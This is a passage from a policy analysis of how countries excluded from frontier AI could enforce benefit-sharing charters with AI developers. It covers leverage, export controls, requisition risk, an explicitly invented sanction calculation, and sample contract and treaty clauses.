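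Market access is the easiest form of leverage to use. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Similar pressure would probably work on other American developers, because they want foreign subscribers to help pay for their data centres. It would probably work less well on Chinese developers, which have released the weights of many of their models, because a government cannot easily stop people from downloading them.

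However, a holder's government may defend its companies. Canada planned to tax the revenue of large digital firms, most of them American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada dropped it a day before the first payments were due. A single country with a medium-sized market is unlikely to win such a dispute, but a group of countries with large markets might, especially if they put the charter's terms into government purchasing contracts instead of banning a product that their own citizens use. Competition between the United States and China also helps them. Dennis and colleagues note that both have reasons to share AI to win allies and customers, so a country refused by one can approach the other.

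Sites and energy could become more valuable. Belfield estimates that a single frontier training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people. If American grids cannot supply that much, developers will look abroad, as they already have in Abu Dhabi. A host country can bargain before construction and threaten to cut off the power afterwards. But it also needs American permission to import the most advanced American chips, and most excluded states do not have gigawatts of spare power. China has expanded its own power supply so fast that it hardly needs foreign sites.

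Minerals can be powerful leverage, though the best example comes from China, which is itself a holder. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and chip-making equipment. Within weeks China suspended them, and the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. China had this leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda mine more than half of the world's tantalum, which is used in small electronic components, but a server needs very little of it, and buyers hold stocks and can use substitutes. An embargo would also hurt phone and car makers long before it affected an AI company.

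Chip-making inputs offer the strongest leverage on the list. According to Dennis and colleagues, the United States has had to coordinate its chip restrictions with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries could ask for a lot, but they are American allies with profitable export industries and little reason to use their influence on Malawi's behalf. American law also covers many foreign machines that contain American technology.

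Customs cooperation gets less attention. To stop banned chips from reaching China through other countries, the US government needs officials in those countries to check shipments. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips. Malaysia could slow enforcement without developing any AI itself, though it would risk losing its own supply of chips.

Under the Montreal model, an excluded state would trade its adherence to restrictions, and the value of that adherence depends on where the limits are set. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to regulate AI trained with from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Most countries would lose nothing for now from a ban at the upper end, since they could not train such models anyway. Governments would have a stronger claim to compensation if the ban were set at the lower end, because it would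 stop work that many of their companies and universities can do.

The threat to resume should grow stronger over time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more states could afford it. The holders would then have good reason to pay for restraint. But a state that carried out the threat might create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, including within its own borders. Withholding market access and customs help is safer.

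### Export controls, security exceptions and requisition

A government might prevent a developer from meeting its charter obligations even if the developer wanted to. In April 2025 the United States told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier rules. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion, but within months the government agreed to license the sales. A similar restriction could block the delivery of chips or weights promised under a charter, with only a few days' notice.

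A treaty would not necessarily stop a leading holder of frontier AI from refusing to share its benefits. Trade agreements usually let a state set aside its obligations when its essential security is at stake. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, that it could review whether the conditions for using that exception were met, but the United States maintains that each state alone can judge its own security interests. An AI charter with the usual exception would therefore give a leading holder a way to excuse itself whenever sharing became inconvenient.

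In a requisition, the government takes goods or services. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents order companies to put government contracts ahead of others, and it protects companies from liability for damages when they obey. If the Pentagon claimed all of a developer's computing capacity during a war, an American court would probably not make the developer pay anyone else for the loss. A foreign tribunal might rule differently, but it could enforce its ruling only against the company's foreign assets.

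The host state must itself join if the charter promises capacity or access that depends on its territory or chips. A developer could place the capacity in a data centre abroad, but American export rules can still apply to American chips there. The host need not join if the developer has already transferred money or shares to a trustee in another country. The trust should not keep its assets in the United States if it serves states that might come into conflict with Washington. In 2021 the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York.

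The parties can also agree in advance who bears the risk of a government order. They could replace the usual force majeure clause with one that excuses delivery but not payment, so a developer unable to supply capacity would owe the market value of that capacity. The host government could still block the payment, but it could not easily reach a deposit in another country.

### Five per cent of a developer's capacity

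The following figures are invented. A developer owns computing capacity that it could rent out for $20 billion a year, and it has promised 5 per cent of that capacity to an international body. The share is worth $1 billion in a normal year, but $10 billion in a crisis such as a pandemic, when many people want to use AI to design drugs.

As before, the developer performs when C < pL + D, that is, when performing costs less than the expected sanction plus any forfeited deposit. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a tribunal would make the developer pay. Suppose also that losing its licence would cost the developer $60 billion, and that the chance of its government revoking the licence is 20 per cent in a normal year but only 5 per cent in a crisis, when the government needs the developer most.

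| Sanction | Expected cost of default, normal year | Result | Expected cost of default, crisis year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of $3 billion | $2.4 billion | Performs | $2.4 billion | Defaults |
| Deposit of $3 billion | $3 billion | Performs | $3 billion | Defaults |
| Loss of licence | $12 billion | Performs | $3 billion | Defaults |
| Payment of 150% of current value, secured by a $3 billion deposit | $1.5 billion | Performs | $12.6 billion | Performs |

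The fixed penalty stays at $3 billion while the gain from default rises, so it fails for the same reason as the penalty in Pakistan's gas contracts. The deposit is certain but too small. A deposit above $10 billion would be enough but expensive to maintain. If the developer's capital costs 9 per cent a year and the deposit earns 4 per cent, each $10 billion held costs the developer $500 million a year, half the normal value of the benefit.

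Loss of the licence is by far the largest sanction, but it still fails in the crisis because it works only if the government is more than 17 per cent likely to impose it. The payment linked to current value succeeds because it grows with the developer's temptation to breach. In the crisis, the developer would owe $15 billion. The trustee would hand over the first $3 billion at once, and the developer would face an 80 per cent chance of having to pay the remaining $12 billion. The developer would still meet its obligations if that chance fell to 60 per cent.

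Money is a poor substitute for capacity, however, because if the developer defaulted and paid $15 billion, the recipients might find none for sale at any price. The payment is meant to deter the developer from defaulting, and it offers no protection if a government takes the chips.

### Sample clauses

The strongest arrangement would combine a standard contract with each developer, a treaty with the developer's host state, and assets held in trust to secure the contract. The contract could read as follows.

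1. In every quarter the Developer shall provide the Institution with 5 per cent of its computing capacity, measured in hours of use of each type of chip, with the same priority as the Developer's own work.
2. For any capacity that it fails to provide, the Developer shall pay 150 per cent of the highest price at which it bought or sold equivalent capacity in that quarter.
3. If a government order prevents delivery, the Developer shall pay 100 per cent of that price. No government order excuses payment.
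4. Before this contract takes effect, the Developer shall deposit assets worth three times the annual value of its share with a trustee outside the Host State. The trustee shall pay the Institution within 14 days of an arbitrator's decision, and the Developer shall restore the deposit within 60 days.
5. The Developer may suspend a user for ten days on evidence of misuse listed in the annex. An independent panel shall decide any longer suspension, and the Institution shall give the suspended capacity to other users.
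6. If the Institution does not start a claim within 30 days of a shortfall, any Participating State may start it on the Institution's behalf.

The treaty would add two clauses for governments.

7. The Host State shall make performance of this contract a condition of the Developer's licence. If it prevents delivery, it shall give the panel its reasons within seven days and shall not prevent payment.
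8. If an arbitrator finds shortfalls of more than one fifth in two successive quarters, a Participating State may suspend the market access and tax privileges that it grants to developers from the Host State. Its duties on AI safety continue.

Several of these provisions respond to failures in earlier regimes. A developer that falsely accused a user of misuse would gain nothing, because the capacity would go to someone else. States could bring a claim if the international body was afraid to, which SMTA2 does not allow. A disappointed state could retaliate without making AI more dangerous, whereas NPT members had little to suspend except their own restraint in developing nuclear weapons.

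A developer with a clear lead, and the state that hosts it, would have little reason to sign. The deposit ties up capital, the payment clause could cost $15 billion in one bad year, and the host would give up control of a strategic resource when it most wanted to keep it. Each clause that makes default more expensive also gives them more reason to stay out, as the seabed negotiators discovered. The excluded states could try to make market access conditional on signing, but they would first have to agree among themselves, and the United States has shown that it will retaliate.

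This objection probably rules out the full package today. It is weaker against a smaller version in which a developer puts shares in trust abroad while their future value is still uncertain. The shares would not give anyone computing capacity in a crisis, but the host state would not have to sign anything, and the developer would already have handed them over.
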